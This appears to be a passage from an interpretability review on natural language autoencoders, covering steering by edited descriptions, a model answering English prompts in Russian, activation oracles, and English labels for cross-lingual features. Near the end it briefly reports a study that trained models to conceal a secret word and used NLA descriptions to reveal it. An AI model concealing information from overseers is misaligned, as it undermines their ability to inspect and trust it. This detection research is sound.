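In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly in an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions more accurate. When they had applied a similar reward throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague. For one text about a Korean language programme, it mentioned a "likely university setting". They also found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less useful for dating old prose, even as reconstruction improved. The age of a text shows partly in its style, so better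 reconstruction doesn't guarantee better information about style.

### Changing one word of a description

An NLA also offers a way to change one factor by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of the carrot couplet, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then calculated

steering vector = state rebuilt from edited text − state rebuilt from original text

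Adding this vector to Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about half the time. Some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

One could similarly replace "formal" with "casual" and leave the words about the topic alone, but what else changes in the vector depends on the reconstructor. If the reconstructor associates formality with law, the edit will also move the vector away from law.

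### English prompts and Russian replies

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find out why. In one case, its descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

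The researchers examined five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model began to write in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected, and later confirmed, that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

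The training data and the champagne test make this much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone. The case also shows that a hidden state can represent a different language from the one the text is written in. The prompts were in English, but the states encoded a guess about the user and, in effect, a control signal for the reply.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in ordinary writing. They used 849 English essays by people with nine native languages, including English, and removed any that gave away the writer's native language. When asked to identify that language, Qwen3-8B was more accurate from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essays, for almost every wording of the question. The states must therefore contain clues to the writer's native language, although the verbaliser may have inferred the language from those clues.

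Researchers can also ask about language directly with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about a hidden state, such as "What language is this text in?" Oracles learn from questions with known answers. In the version that Denamganaï describes, the oracle adds the hidden state h to its own state r at a placeholder token:

new state = r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Asking an oracle a question lets researchers target one property, but the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the user was Russian might answer yes because that sounds plausible. An NLA's mention of Russian is better evidence because no such question prompted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by about 10%. In Denamganaï's test of true and false accounts, an oracle's answers gave the judge a gain of 19%, so oracles didn't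 solve the problem with details either.

### English labels for other languages

These NLAs write their descriptions in English. The closest evidence on how well English descriptions apply to other languages comes from labels for SAE features. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features in Gemma 3 27B that responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic English labels described content. If the labels were right, the features should also have responded to the same sentence in Serbian. They failed to respond to the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as they failed to respond to an English paraphrase.

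Some of that gap comes from choosing features that already worked in English. But that choice can't explain why the features failed up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin, since the two versions had exactly the same words. A label can name the right concept without showing that the feature works less well in another language or script, and translating the label into Serbian wouldn't add that information.

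Researchers could test this more directly by using NLAs to describe differences between hidden states. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the original models with versions trained to conceal a secret word. For most of these versions, the description of the difference revealed the word. Researchers could describe the difference between a sentence and its translation in the same way, to see whether it includes anything besides language.

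Researchers could also train verbalisers to write in other languages. An English verbaliser can write "wall" for both *Wand* and *Mauer*, so anyone translating its description into German has to guess which German word fits. A German verbaliser would have to use one or the other. If it usually produced the right word for hidden states from German text, those states would contain a distinction that the English descriptions omit.
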